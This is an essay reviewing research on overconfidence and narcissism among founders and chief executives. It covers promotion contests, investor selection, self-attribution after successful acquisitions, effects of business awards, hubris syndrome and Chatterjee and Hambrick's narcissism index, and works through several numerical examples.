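*Overconfidence*, a paper on why businesses fail, proposes that most entrepreneurs are unusually overconfident and that most fail because of it. The high failure rate of new companies is poor evidence for this, because founders who knew they had one chance in five, and thought the prize worth the risk, would also fail four times in five. Comparing overconfident founders with others is a better test. *Entrepreneurial overconfidence and firm survival* (2017) found that overconfident founders' companies began with lower returns on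 assets than others in their industry but may have improved slightly more from 2004 to 2007.

Busenitz suggested that overconfidence and reliance on rules of thumb could be a great advantage in a company's start-up years and a danger as it matures, though he noted that research had not yet established how either affects performance.

Selection can also hide overconfidence. By the end of Fahlenbrach's data, 33 percent of the 372 founder-CEOs had handed over to a non-founder, and another 19 percent had left the data because their companies were bought or merged. If boards and buyers tend to remove the founders with the worst judgement, those who remain will be less overconfident than founders in general. Only 13.6 percent of Fahlenbrach's founders owned more than a quarter of their company's shares, so most of the others could probably have lost their jobs, unless they held super-voting shares.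 Controlling founders do not face this selection, so they may be more overconfident than the average founder-CEO in these studies.

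## Why promotion and fundraising favour overconfident leaders

The contests that bring people to the top can favor the overconfident, although boards and buyers may later remove some founders with poor judgement. In *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a review of research on chief executives' careers, Guenzel and Malmendier reject the idea that selection, learning and market discipline are enough to keep badly mistaken managers out of top jobs. Economists used to argue that competition would keep them out.

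### The winner is usually a gambler

In a hypothetical company with 100 equally able managers, 20 underrate risk, and each of them takes an independent gamble with a 10 percent chance of a large win. The other 80 play safe and produce modest, steady results. The chance that at least one gamble succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If the company promotes whoever has the best record, it will usually promote one of the 20 who underrate risk, even though they are a minority and no abler than the rest.

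The gamble may also be bad for the company. On average, two gamblers win and 18 lose. If a win earns $5 million and a loss costs $1 million, the 20 gambles together lose $8 million. A board that looks only at a winner's record sees the $5 million gain. To judge the winner properly, it would have to find the 18 people who took the same gamble and lost, some of whom have probably left the company.

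People at the top of an organization have won several contests for promotion, as an article in the magazine Discover points out. If 20 percent of new managers are overconfident, and they are one and a half times as likely as their colleagues to win each promotion, they will make up 27 percent of managers one level up and 56 percent four levels up.

Long shots work less well when only a few people are competing. If four managers want a job and three play safe, a gamble that succeeds 10 percent of the time gives the fourth a 10 percent chance of getting it, while playing safe would give him a 25 percent chance. When everyone else plays safe and a failed gamble rules a manager out, gambling improves his odds only if the gamble's chance of success is greater than one divided by the number of candidates. In a small group of finalists, moderate risks are therefore more likely to improve a manager's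 odds than wild ones.

### Why a careful board may still promote him

In *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, Goel and Thakor (2008) modeled a promotion contest in which the board acts entirely in shareholders' interest. The board doesn't know each manager's ability, so it judges them by their projects' results. Overconfident managers underestimate risk and choose riskier projects. Their results vary more, so the best result in the company is more likely to be one of theirs.

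The board may be right to promote successful managers even if it knows that some of them were lucky. For example, four managers each have a 50 percent chance of being highly able. One is overconfident and takes on a risky project, which succeeds 40 percent of the time under a highly able manager and 20 percent of the time under anyone else. The other three choose safe projects that would succeed under any manager, so the board learns nothing about their ability from the results.

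If the risky project succeeds, the chance that its manager is highly able rises from one half to two thirds (0.4 divided by 0.6), and a board that wants the most able person should choose him. If it fails, the chance drops to about 43 percent, and the board should choose one of his three rivals. The project succeeds 30 percent of the time, so even though the board reasons correctly, the overconfident manager has a 30 percent chance of becoming chief executive, while each rival has about a 23 percent chance.

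This argument only works if results are some evidence of ability. If success were pure luck, as in the example with 100 managers, a careful board would learn nothing from a win and would have no reason to reward it.

In Goel and Thakor's model, some overconfidence in a chief executive raises the company's value once he has the job because it offsets his caution, but too much lowers it because he accepts projects that lose money on average. A chief executive who is merely less averse to risk makes choices closer to those of shareholders who care only about the average return, while an overconfident one can take more risk than those shareholders would want because he misjudges the odds.

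Goel and Thakor also find that overconfident chief executives gather too little information. Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It looks favorable to the chief executive at first, and 70 percent of projects that do so succeed. For 10, he could commission a study that would reveal whether this one will succeed. In 30 percent of cases the study would save the company from losing 100, so it is worth 30 on average and he should pay for it. But if he is 95 percent sure the project will succeed, he thinks the study is worth only 5 and skips it, which costs shareholders 20 on average.

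### Winning by working harder

Overconfident people may also win promotions through effort. *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2025) models two workers competing for one promotion. Each worker's ability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and neither the workers nor the firm can observe it directly. The overconfident worker overestimates his chance of having high ability. He believes that his ability is below any value x with probability x^γ, where γ is greater than 1, but the true probability is x. If γ is 2, he expects his ability to be two thirds when he should expect one half.

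A worker's output in the first job depends on his effort multiplied by his ability. Someone who overrates his ability therefore overrates what an extra hour of work will achieve, so he works longer. The extra work teaches him skills, and the firm promotes whoever will be more productive, counting both ability and skills.

If the overconfident worker's extra hours give him a lead of 0.2 in skills, he wins the promotion 68 percent of the time. His ability averages 0.61 when he wins, while his rival's averages 0.73 when she wins, because she must overcome his lead. Adding the 0.2 brings his average to 0.81, so he is still the more productive winner on average. Bastani and colleagues find that, in general, an overconfident worker wins promotion more often than his rival and, when he wins, is less able on average but more productive than she is when she wins.

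The firm in this model knows that the worker is overconfident and is still right to promote him. However, the model leaves out the main worry about overconfident chief executives, because workers in the senior job put in the minimum effort and make no risky decisions, so their overconfidence cannot do any damage. The result also depends on effort and ability reinforcing each other. If effort can substitute for ability, both workers try equally hard and the overconfident one loses his advantage.

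Bastani and colleagues focus mainly on differences between men and women, since many studies have found men to be more overconfident. They cite research by Anna Adamecz-Völgyi and Nikki Shure that attributes between 5 and 11 percent of the gender gap in top jobs to men's overconfidence. In an earlier version of their paper, *Overconfidence and Gender Equality in the Labor Market* (2023), they showed that a suitable cap on effort, such as a limit on working hours, would remove the part of the gap that comes from overconfidence.

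### Chief executives compared with other people

If these theories are right, chief executives should be more overconfident than people who never reach the top. For *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013) gave personality tests to chief executives and chief financial officers in the United States and abroad. Chief executives were much more optimistic than the general public and much more willing to take risks than people of similar age.

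In the United States, 80 percent of chief executives were "very optimistic," compared with 65 percent of finance chiefs, according to a summary from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. Only 5 percent of finance chiefs thought they were more optimistic than their own chief executive.

Optimism on a personality test is not the same as overconfidence, because life has gone well for most chief executives and some of them may be right to expect that to continue. The difference in risk tolerance also complicates the theory, because people who knowingly take risks would win promotion contests in the same way as people who underestimate risks.

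The tests also cannot show that selection caused the differences. Graham and colleagues surveyed executives only once, after they had reached senior jobs, and note that an executive may learn a trait at work. Success and power may also make people more confident after they are appointed. Researchers would need evidence from before the promotion to separate these explanations.

### Which candidate the board chooses

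In *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020), Banerjee, Dai and colleagues measured executives' confidence while they were still candidates, using the value of each executive's unexercised options relative to the share price. They compared candidates within the same company, so differences between companies could not explain the result.

Companies with more confident executives were more likely to appoint an insider, and the insider they chose tended to be one of the more confident. Each job had about four internal candidates, so an average candidate had a 25 percent chance. One standard deviation more confidence, roughly the typical distance from the average, raised that to about 30 percent. An earlier draft, *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014), found signs that the advantage might reverse at very high levels of confidence.

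A rising share price makes executives look overconfident. Comparing executives at the same company removes much of this problem, but one who received his options earlier, at a lower price, will still look more confident than a colleague who received them later. The draft found the same result among executives who had been with the company for at least four years, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The favorite for the top job may also hold on to his options because he expects to be promoted.

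The link between confidence and promotion was strongest at companies with busy or entrenched boards. Busy boards have many directors who also sit on other companies' boards. Entrenched boards are hard to replace, for instance because the company has strong takeover defenses or only some directors face election each year. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that these boards spend too little time working out whether a candidate succeeded through skill or luck. The UNSW Business School, where two of the researchers work, used the findings to recommend limiting how many boards a director may join.

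The draft's results on company performance make it harder to call these appointments mistakes. Companies with busy or entrenched boards showed no significant fall in value after appointing a more confident chief executive. Large and low-risk companies did better under one, perhaps because they needed someone willing to take more risk. The evidence that boards confuse luck with skill is therefore indirect. More worryingly, companies whose past acquisitions had gone badly were especially likely to promote a confident executive, who would probably buy more companies.

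Other research suggests that boards take overconfidence into account when choosing a chief executive. Li and Tong (2022), in *Who shall succeed?*, divided managers into overconfident, rational and diffident. When a chief executive retired normally, boards tended to choose a successor of the same type. They tended to choose a rational successor, whatever the previous chief executive's type, when they had fired that person or when the company was in decline or changing its strategy.

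A board that has just had a bad experience with an overconfident chief executive may be wrong to avoid appointing another. In the study by Kowalzick and colleagues, overconfident successors did better at rescuing declining companies.

Boards also seem to have some ability to judge quality. Quigley et al. (2020) studied 766 American chief executives and found that those whom boards initially paid more than expected generally performed better later, though boards were far from uniformly accurate. Clemens Otto of HEC Paris found that optimistic chief executives earned less than their peers (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2015). Boards may value them less, but optimists also overestimate what their shares and bonuses will be worth, as in the pay model of Gervais and colleagues, so a board can hire them for less.

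### Why founders overrate the idea they choose

Founders do not need a board to promote them, but most need other people's money. By the time they ask for it, they have chosen one idea over others, and that choice alone can make them too optimistic.

Van den Steen (2004) showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that a person who picks the option he thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one he has overestimated than one he has underestimated. Suppose a founder has three ideas, each with a 30 percent chance of success. He judges each separately and is equally likely to put its chance at 20 or 40 percent, so his estimates are right on average. But he pursues the idea with the highest estimate, which will be 40 percent unless he has underrated all three, a one-in-eight chance. On average, he will believe that the idea he pursues has a 37.5 percent chance of success,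 when it has a 30 percent chance.

The winning bidder in Roll's account of takeovers makes the same mistake when he buys the company he has overvalued most. The founder could correct for it by lowering his estimate after choosing an idea, and the more ideas he has rejected, the more he needs to lower it. But people in Van den Steen's model trust their own beliefs even when others disagree.

A founder who chose a plan because he thought it was good will tend to credit the plan if it succeeds and blame outside events if it fails. He will also tend to expect to outperform others, because he believes they chose worse plans. An outsider who rated the plan lower would see more luck in a success and less bad luck in a failure.

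### Why societies may need some overconfident founders

Bernardo and Welch (2001) argue in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* that overconfident people persist, even though their mistakes harm them, because others learn from what they do.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to invest in a new technology. Each has private evidence that is right two thirds of the time, and each can see what earlier people decided but not why. If the first two invest, the third should too, even if her own evidence is unfavourable. The first two people's favourable evidence gives 4 to 1 odds that the technology works, and hers only cuts the odds to 2 to 1. Everyone after her is in the same position, so they all invest, and their private evidence is never revealed. The first two will both be wrong one time in nine, and a thousand people may then copy their mistake.

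An overconfident person who decides third trusts his own evidence and refuses to invest. He will be wrong two times out of three, but everyone else learns from his refusal that his evidence was unfavorable. The next person with doubts then has a reason to act on them too. In the same way, an overconfident founder may invest in something that everyone else has dismissed.

A group can have too many overconfident people, because they fail more often. According to Bernardo and Welch, the best proportion depends on the group's size, how overconfident these people are and how accurate private evidence is. The group benefits when many people try different things and the others survive to learn from them. This gives the group no reason to put all its resources under one overconfident person's control, or to accept a failure so large that nobody could use the lesson.

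### What investors can see

Investors cannot observe a founder's true chance of success, and the founder's own estimate may mislead them. Suppose ten founders each have a 30 percent chance. Eight report it correctly, and two sincerely report 60 percent. An investor who requires at least a 35 percent chance and trusts the founders' estimates will fund only the two overconfident founders.

Being equally suspicious of every founder doesn't solve the investor's problem. If she cuts every estimate by a third, the eight realistic founders' estimates drop to 20 percent and the two overconfident founders' to 40, so she still funds the overconfident two. She needs evidence that doesn't come from the founders, such as how often similar companies have succeeded. If she knew that only three in ten had, she would fund none of the founders.

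Past results can also mislead investors. *Investment strategy and selection bias* presents a model in which investors look at the returns on similar projects that went ahead and invest if the average return exceeds the cost. They don't see the projects that earlier investors turned down. Suppose ten projects cost 100 each, and earlier investors funded the five that would return 130 and rejected the five that would return 50. A newcomer sees an average return of 130, but the average across all ten is only 90. She will therefore invest too readily, even if she doesn't overrate her own talent. Careful investors can make the problem worse for others, because rejecting weak projects makes the visible record look better.

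Evidence from listed companies is mixed on whether investors recognise overconfidence. Lee and colleagues found that investors seemed unaware of it in founders. But share prices fell further when the chief executives Malmendier and Tate classed as overconfident announced acquisitions, and in the study of class actions, shareholders sued overconfident chief executives more often. Investors may therefore reward a confident founder at first and punish him later, once there are deals and results to judge. These studies did not examine founders pitching to their first investors, who have much less information than buyers of listed shares.

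Investors can also protect themselves without knowing exactly how overconfident a founder is. The economists Augustin Landier and David Thesmar argued in 2009 that short-term debt suits optimistic entrepreneurs. The loan soon comes due, and if the business is doing badly, the lender can refuse to renew it or take control. A founder who puts the chance of trouble at 5 percent will ask for less in return for accepting these terms than one who puts it at 30 percent. Graham and colleagues found that optimistic chief executives did use more short-term debt. Public shareholders have no such protection if the founder keeps super-voting shares.

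## How success and fame make chief executives more confident

Promotion and fundraising favor people who are already overconfident, but success in the job may also make a realistic executive overconfident. Some evidence suggests that executives are overconfident before they take the job. Kaplan and colleagues used late exercise of stock options as a measure of overconfidence. The executives who exercised late had already shown some of the traits that go with overconfidence in interviews held mostly before they became chief executives. The researchers found similar links when they measured overconfidence from earnings forecasts instead.

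If the job adds to a chief executive's overconfidence, a board cannot avoid the problem just by choosing the right person. Neither can investors who back a level-headed founder and let him keep control for decades.

### Taking credit for luck

People tend to credit their own skill for success and blame luck or other people for failure. Psychologists call this self-attribution bias. As a result, a run of good luck raises people's confidence more than an equal run of bad luck lowers it.

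Suppose a skilled executive's projects succeed 60 percent of the time and an unskilled executive's 40 percent. A new chief executive thinks he is equally likely to be either. Each success should multiply the odds that he is skilled by 1.5 (60/40), and each failure should divide them by 1.5. After four successes and six failures, a typical record for an unskilled executive, he should put the chance that he is skilled at 31 percent. But if he dismisses four of the failures as bad luck, he counts four successes against two failures and puts the chance at 69 percent. If he has the same results in ten more projects and again dismisses four failures, he puts the chance at 84 percent, when it should be 16 percent.

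An executive can reasonably become more confident after a success. With three successes and no failures, he should raise his estimate from 50 percent to 77. The bias lies in how he treats his failures, so evidence that successful executives become bolder is not enough to show that they are biased.

Wade, Porac and colleagues (2006), in *The Burden of Celebrity*, cite research from the 1980s in which managers credited good results to good management and blamed poor ones on events they could not control. An executive might say this to protect his job without believing it, so researchers have looked for signs of self-attribution in what executives do after a success.

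### Repeat acquirers

In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, Billett and Qian (2008) followed individual chief executives from one acquisition to the next, using deals between listed American companies up to 2002. Investors hardly reacted to a chief executive's first deal, but the buyer's shares fell by an average of 1.5 percent when it announced later ones, according to Newswise's *Researchers link questionable mergers to CEO arrogance*.

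Chief executives whose earlier acquisitions had done well were more likely to buy again. Their past success did not reduce the losses on later deals, although they should have done better than other executives if skill had produced that success. Billett and Qian think that the outcome of an acquisition is largely chance, and that executives whose first deals succeed wrongly credit their own skill.

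The executives also bought more of their own companies' shares, net of sales, before later deals than before their first. These purchases, like late exercise of options, suggest that they believed in their deals, although some may have bought to reassure investors.

One of the main challenges to this account comes from Richard Roll, who proposed the hubris hypothesis. *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2009) shows that returns can decline from deal to deal even when a chief executive is rational and learning from experience. For example, a cautious buyer might offer 110 for a company worth 130 to him. Investors welcome the bargain, so he learns that he can bid higher and offers 120 for the next company like it. His shareholders' gain drops from 20 to 10, but a lower bid might have lost the second company.

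An overconfident buyer's returns could instead rise from one deal to the next. If he pays 140 for the first company and his own company's share price falls, he may offer 135 for the next. The same three economists found in a working paper, *Corporate serial acquisitions*, that returns rose from deal to deal for chief executives who were likely to be hubristic and fell for those likely to be rational. Their later study, *Serial acquirer bidding* (2011), found that both kinds of executive adjusted their bids in response to investors' reactions to earlier deals.

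These results make it hard to treat declining returns as proof of growing overconfidence. But the rational buyer in the example has no reason to raise his bid above 130, so learning does not easily explain why Billett and Qian's repeat acquirers lost money for their shareholders.

Investors' expectations might explain it. If investors are sure a company will soon make a purchase worth 5 to its shareholders, the share price already includes that 5. When the company announces a purchase worth only 3, the price falls by 2, even though the deal benefits shareholders. Billett and Qian themselves found that investors anticipate deals in this way.

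*Solving Serial Acquirer Puzzles* (Macias, Rau and Stouraitis, 2025) adjusted acquirers' returns for what investors expected. After the adjustment, returns still declined for less frequent acquirers but not for the most frequent ones. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of the research describes one group of companies as "marathoners" that almost never stop buying. If each successful deal made an executive more overconfident, returns should have declined most at companies like these.

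In *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, Petmezas and Doukas agree with Billett and Qian that earlier success makes buyers overconfident. They also found lower announcement returns for overconfident buyers. But one of their two measures of overconfidence was having already made several acquisitions, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. Their other measure, executives' dealings in their own companies' shares, is more useful. The research on repeat acquirers is consistent with self-attribution, but it does not rule out other explanations.

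### Award-winning chief executives

Success can also make an executive famous, and praise from strangers may persuade him that his results were all his own doing. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) studied what happened after chief executives won prestigious business awards. They compiled a list of more than 250 winners from ten sources, according to *The Superstar CEO Curse* in MIT Sloan Management Review. The article gives the "best manager" lists in BusinessWeek and Forbes as examples of such awards.

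Comparing the winners' results before and after the award would be misleading. Magazines honor executives who have just had an excellent year, which is usually due in part to luck. Suppose a hundred companies would each beat the market by 2 percentage points in a year of average luck, but luck can move the result by up to 30 points in either direction. The ten award winners might have beaten the market by 28 points. The next year, with average luck, they will beat it by 2. The award will seem to have lowered their results by 26 points, even though their chief executives have not changed.

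To deal with this, Malmendier and Tate compared the winners with chief executives who were about as likely to win but did not. They estimated each executive's chance of winning from traits of the executive and the company, including the company's size and past share returns. In the example, a company that beat the market by 28 points without winning an award would also fall back to 2 points above it. If the winners' companies fell to 3 points below the market instead, the end of their good luck could not explain the extra 5-point drop.

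After the awards, the winners' companies did worse than before and worse than the matched companies. But the winners' pay rose, in absolute terms and relative to that of other top executives. They also spent more time on outside activities, such as writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. Their companies became more likely to manage their earnings, using accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier.

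These effects were strongest at companies with weak corporate governance, where shareholders and directors had less power over the chief executive. That is a reason to worry about famous founders whom nobody can overrule, although the study did not single them out.

It is less clear that overconfidence caused the decline. An executive busy writing a book may neglect his company without overrating his judgement, and one who uses his fame to negotiate a raise may be judging his bargaining position correctly. Malmendier and Tate also acknowledge that matching cannot account for traits they could not measure, such as charisma, and that magazines may tend to pick executives who are about to do badly anyway.

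### Fame without recklessness

Each year the magazine Financial World awarded medals to chief executives whom other executives and analysts had rated highly. Wade and colleagues studied these medals at 278 large American companies from 1992 to 1996. Investors liked the medals at first, and the winners' shares beat the market by about a quarter of a percentage point the day after the announcement.

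The results over the following 240 trading days depended on how Wade and colleagues calculated the expected return. The winners' shares fell 8.23 percent short when the expected return was based on how each company's shares had moved relative to the market in the months before the award. Under that method, a company that had been beating the market had to keep doing so to avoid showing a loss. When the researchers subtracted only the market's return, the shares gained 2.38 percent, which could easily be chance. The loss under the first method may be no more than the usual decline after a peak, the problem that Malmendier and Tate's matching was meant to solve.

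The medal winners earned more than other chief executives when their companies did well but less when their companies did badly, perhaps because boards had come to believe that the chief executive was responsible for the results. A famous chief executive who takes credit for good years may find it harder to blame the economy for bad ones.

Some famous chief executives even seem to become more careful. In *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums*, Cho, Arthurs and colleagues (2016) found that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller premiums than others in 392 acquisitions between 1988 and 2000. This is hard to reconcile with Hayward and Hambrick's finding that executives praised in the press paid larger premiums.

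The celebrities did pay higher premiums when their companies had recently done much better or much worse than the industry average, especially if their fame was new. Overconfidence could explain the high premiums after unusually good results, but it is a poor explanation for those after bad ones. Cho and colleagues suggest that celebrity executives are usually careful to protect their status, but take bigger risks when they feel pressure to live up to it.

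*High-profile leadership* found that companies with celebrity chief executives also held more cash, and interpreted this as caution by people with more to lose. But overconfidence could also explain it, because an executive who thinks his company's shares are undervalued may save cash to avoid issuing new ones.

The link between fame and poor accounting is also uncertain. HKUST's *CEO reputation and earnings quality* (2010) summarizes research that used press coverage to measure the reputations of chief executives at S&P 500 companies from 1992 to 2001. Companies with less reliable reported profits were more likely to hire a well-known chief executive, and there was some evidence that the new executive made them more reliable. A researcher who compared companies at one point in time might therefore blame famous executives for problems they had been hired to fix. This hiring pattern does not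 explain why earnings management increased after the executives in Malmendier and Tate's study won their awards.

### The hubris syndrome

David Owen and Jonathan Davidson have proposed a hubris syndrome, which would be a more drastic change than a rise in confidence after a few good deals. Owen, who had stopped practicing medicine some forty years before proposing the syndrome, told New York psychiatrists in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010) that it tends to fade as a person loses power.

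*Psychiatry and politicians* (Russell, 2011) lists the 14 signs of hubris syndrome that Owen and Davidson proposed. A leader has the syndrome if he shows at least three, including at least one of five that are not criteria for any established personality disorder. Those five are identifying himself with his nation or organization, using the royal "we," being certain that history or God will vindicate him, acting restlessly and impulsively, and letting moral conviction override practicality and cost. Seven of the 14 signs are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, and Owen and Davidson did not know exactly how the two conditions were related.

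The rule is easy to satisfy. A chief executive who is too sure of himself, worries too much about his image and sees the company as an extension of himself already has three signs, including one of the special five. Many founders would probably qualify without being ill.

Owen and Davidson used historical records to apply their criteria to American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, reports that Owen judged Harry Truman, Dwight Eisenhower, Gerald Ford and Ronald Reagan unaffected. He saw some hubristic traits in Theodore Roosevelt but thought Roosevelt also had bipolar disorder.

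Much of Owen's evidence concerned George W. Bush and Tony Blair, whom he criticized for going to war in Iraq without adequate plans for the aftermath. He conceded that he was writing too soon after the events to have a historian's distance. For this reason, Russell used David Lloyd George and Richard Nixon as examples instead.

Hindsight can still distort judgments made from a distance, because everyone knows how these leaders' careers ended. People hailed Lloyd George as the man who won the First World War, and a biographer who knows about his later fall may describe the same self-assurance as strength in 1918 and arrogance in 1922. Nixon had anxiety and depression and misused alcohol, so it is hard to tell how much of his behavior came from holding power. It would be fairer to have people judge leaders using only records from before the outcome was known.

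The signs of hubris fade after a leader loses power, but this may only be because someone out of office has fewer chances to show them. He has no government to identify with and no risky decisions to make.

Other doctors doubt that the syndrome belongs in medicine. Russell quotes a critic, MacSuibhne, who thinks that leaders growing out of control is a political problem and that calling it a disease is a mistake. The psychiatrist Simon Wessely warned against using pejorative terms for people whose behavior is difficult or dangerous. Russell is more sympathetic, but would replace the long list of signs with a judgement about whether a leader is making unwise, risky decisions that harm the people he represents. This would make hindsight an even bigger problem, because the harm often becomes clear only later.

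In an afterword to Russell's article, Owen wrote that the syndrome was not uncommon among powerful leaders in business and banking. He called for case studies of the oil company BP and the British banks RBS and HBOS. All three had recently suffered disasters, so case studies of them would be weak evidence for the same reason as AOL's merger with Time Warner.

According to the British Psychological Society, Owen and Davidson put most hope in holding leaders accountable and limiting their time in power, as the United States does by allowing presidents only two terms. Neither remedy depends on a medical diagnosis. A founder with a majority of the votes has no term limit unless he agrees to one, for instance by accepting super-voting shares that convert to ordinary shares after a set number of years.

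## Narcissistic chief executives and erratic strategy

The hubris syndrome that Owen and Davidson describe is a response to power, but some chief executives already need admiration when they take the job. In Jones's *Driving change for self-aggrandisement*, the management researcher Daniel Mack explains that an overconfident leader is narcissistic only if a need for adulation drives what he does.

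The two traits therefore predict different conduct. An overconfident executive will approve a project he overrates even if no one is watching, though good evidence about the odds might stop him. A narcissist who wants the publicity will go ahead despite such evidence, but he may lose interest if the press stops paying attention.

Many executives are probably both narcissistic and overconfident. *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking* (Chatterjee and Hambrick, 2011) cites research in which narcissists overrated their own intelligence, creativity and leadership.

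### Big wins and big losses

Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick had already published the study on which much of the later research builds, *It's all about me* (2007). The two looked for signs of narcissism in public documents. They studied 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004, using these indicators:

- how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report (in the version of the scale they used in 2011, a picture of him alone filling more than half a page scored highest)
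- how prominently he featured in the company's press releases
- how often he used words such as "I" and "me" in interviews
- how his pay compared with that of the second-highest-paid executive, counting cash separately from shares and other awards.

They then compared these scores with what the companies did in later years. The more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more and made more and bigger acquisitions, according to a summary by AMA, a management training organization. Their companies' results were also more extreme and more volatile. For example, if the average company in an industry earns 10 percent on its assets, one that earns 20 percent every year has extreme but steady results, while one that alternates between zero and 20 percent has volatile results, even though it earns the industry average over time.

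Companies led by narcissistic chief executives performed no better or worse on average than other companies. In *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007), a Penn State press release, Chatterjee and Hambrick say narcissism "stimulates distinctive, extreme managerial actions".

The two researchers chose computer companies partly because chief executives there have a lot of freedom to change direction. A narcissist who runs an electricity company with regulated prices may have little chance to be erratic. Companies with turbulent prospects may also choose flamboyant leaders, in which case some of the swings would have happened anyway.

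### Results and applause

For their 2011 article, Chatterjee and Hambrick extended the sample to 152 chief executives and measured each company's combined spending on research, equipment and acquisitions. Less narcissistic executives spent more after a good year and less after a bad one. Highly narcissistic executives' spending depended much less on results, but it rose after favorable press coverage, which had no clear effect on executives who were not narcissistic.

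The researchers found a similar response to praise in a second sample of 131 large acquisitions in many industries from 2001 to 2008. Without recent praise, both highly narcissistic and less narcissistic executives paid a premium of just under 30 percent over the target's market price. After one highly favorable article, the less narcissistic executives paid about 35 percent and the highly narcissistic ones about 43 percent. For a target trading at $1 billion, one such article is associated with an extra $70 million from a less narcissistic executive and an extra $140 million from a highly narcissistic one.

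Narcissism alone did not significantly raise either spending or premiums. Chatterjee and Hambrick concluded that narcissists take more risk when they are being praised, rather than being reckless all the time. Business awards made no clear difference, although executives had recently won one in only 48 of the 542 company-years in the first sample. Bad press was too rare to study, but the researchers suspect that narcissists might also respond to public criticism with a dramatic gamble.

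The evidence that narcissists pay little attention to results is weaker. In the acquisitions sample, they did not respond significantly less than others to their companies' share returns. In *High flying adored*, Kavusan, Mack and colleagues (2025) found that narcissistic chief executives made more acquisitions after their companies had exceeded their performance goals, while the least narcissistic avoided acquisitions. Their data covered 415 acquisitions by 74 American manufacturers from 2002 to 2018.

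This looks like the reverse of the 2011 result, in which the less narcissistic executives were the ones who became bolder after success. But the studies used different measures. Chatterjee and Hambrick counted spending on research and equipment as well as acquisitions, and a new production line seldom makes the news. After a good year, a modest executive might spend the profits on a production line while a narcissistic one buys a rival. This explanation would fit both studies, but neither tested it.

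### Waiting for an audience

If narcissists act for an audience, they should be bold mainly when people are paying attention. Wolf-Christian Gerstner, Andreas König, Albrecht Enders and Hambrick tested this in *CEO Narcissism, Audience Engagement, and Organizational Adoption of Technological Discontinuities* (2013). They followed large drug companies from 1980 to 2008, as biotechnology changed drug discovery. Narcissistic chief executives moved into biotechnology more aggressively, for example by buying biotech companies, when media interest in the field was high. When interest was low, they were no more likely to act than their peers, according to The Conference Board (2013), a business research organization.

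An overconfident executive has no obvious reason to invest more when biotechnology is widely covered in the press, because coverage does not change his opinion of his own ability. A sensible executive might take wide coverage as a sign that the technology is becoming important. That would explain why companies in general invested more when coverage was high, but not why narcissistic executives reacted more strongly than others.

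Gerstner, Koenig and colleagues (2015) later corrected an error in the statistical models behind two of the study's hypotheses. The website Retraction Watch judged in *Paper on narcissistic CEOs earns big correction* that the main idea still held.

The drug companies needed to adopt biotechnology eventually, so in this case a craving for attention pushed some of them in a useful direction. In a 2011 press release from the business school IMD, Enders warned that it was just as easy to imagine narcissists investing heavily in technologies that fail.

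A need for admiration may also affect decisions that have little to do with judging odds. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which researchers scored Fortune 500 chief executives on the size of their pay, signatures and photographs. Higher scorers were more likely to seek further status, such as chairing the board, and to speak against remote work early in the pandemic. The researchers argue in Knowledge at Wharton that such leaders want employees in the office because it is hard to enjoy people's admiration by email. Overconfidence would not explain this preference, but executives with high pay and large headquarters might have other reasons to want employees in the office.

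Narcissistic chief executives may also act differently from other people just to show that they know better. Research on 300 large American companies from 1997 to 2006, described by INSEAD Knowledge, found that narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from companies where they had worked. They were less influenced by strategies that their fellow directors had seen elsewhere, and the most narcissistic sometimes did the opposite of those strategies.

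### Many studies, no clear average

*Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, a 2020 review by Cragun, Olsen and Wright, covered 42 articles. Of these, 23 used Chatterjee and Hambrick's narcissism index or a slightly modified version, so a flaw in the index would affect more than half of the studies reviewed.

Kraft (2022), in *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism*, combined 68 studies to find out why companies led by narcissistic chief executives perform no better or worse on average than others. These executives encouraged innovation, which improved performance, but their other actions probably cancelled out the gain. Narcissistic women innovated less than narcissistic men, but their other actions helped their companies, while the men's did harm.

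Kraft also found that freedom of action increased both the gains and the losses, but increased the losses more, so narcissistic chief executives with a lot of freedom were bad for performance overall. Burkhard and colleagues' review of overconfidence found nearly the opposite. The benefits of overconfidence were generally greater where managers had more freedom. If both findings are right, it matters a great deal whether an unconstrained executive is narcissistic or overconfident. But freedom in such research often means working in a fast-changing industry, which is different from being safe from dismissal by the board.

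The most recent of these reviews, by Honsová et al., combined 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the results depended strongly on how researchers had measured narcissism, which casts doubt on any average. Narcissism often had a weak or even negative link with company performance when executives described themselves, but a small positive one when other people rated them. Indirect measures, such as Chatterjee and Hambrick's index or the size of an executive's signature, gave mixed results. In a statement from the Prague University of Economics and Business, *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, the researchers said the data could not settle whether narcissistic leaders help or harm performance.

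*Narcissism and Leadership*, a review that was not limited to chief executives, found that narcissists were more likely than others to emerge as leaders but no more effective in the role. Their extraversion explained why they were more likely to emerge. Burger, Kanbach and Kraus reviewed research on founders and concluded that narcissism can help with many of the tasks of starting a company, but that its effects may become overwhelmingly negative as the company matures.

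### Photographs, signatures and pay

Chatterjee and Hambrick checked their index in two ways. Executives who moved from one company to another kept similar scores, while successive executives at the same company often had very different ones. The index therefore reflects something about the person, and not just the company's style of annual report. They also asked analysts who specialized in technology companies to rate 40 of the executives for narcissism. The analysts' ratings correlated with the index at 0.82, which is very high for a measure of this kind.

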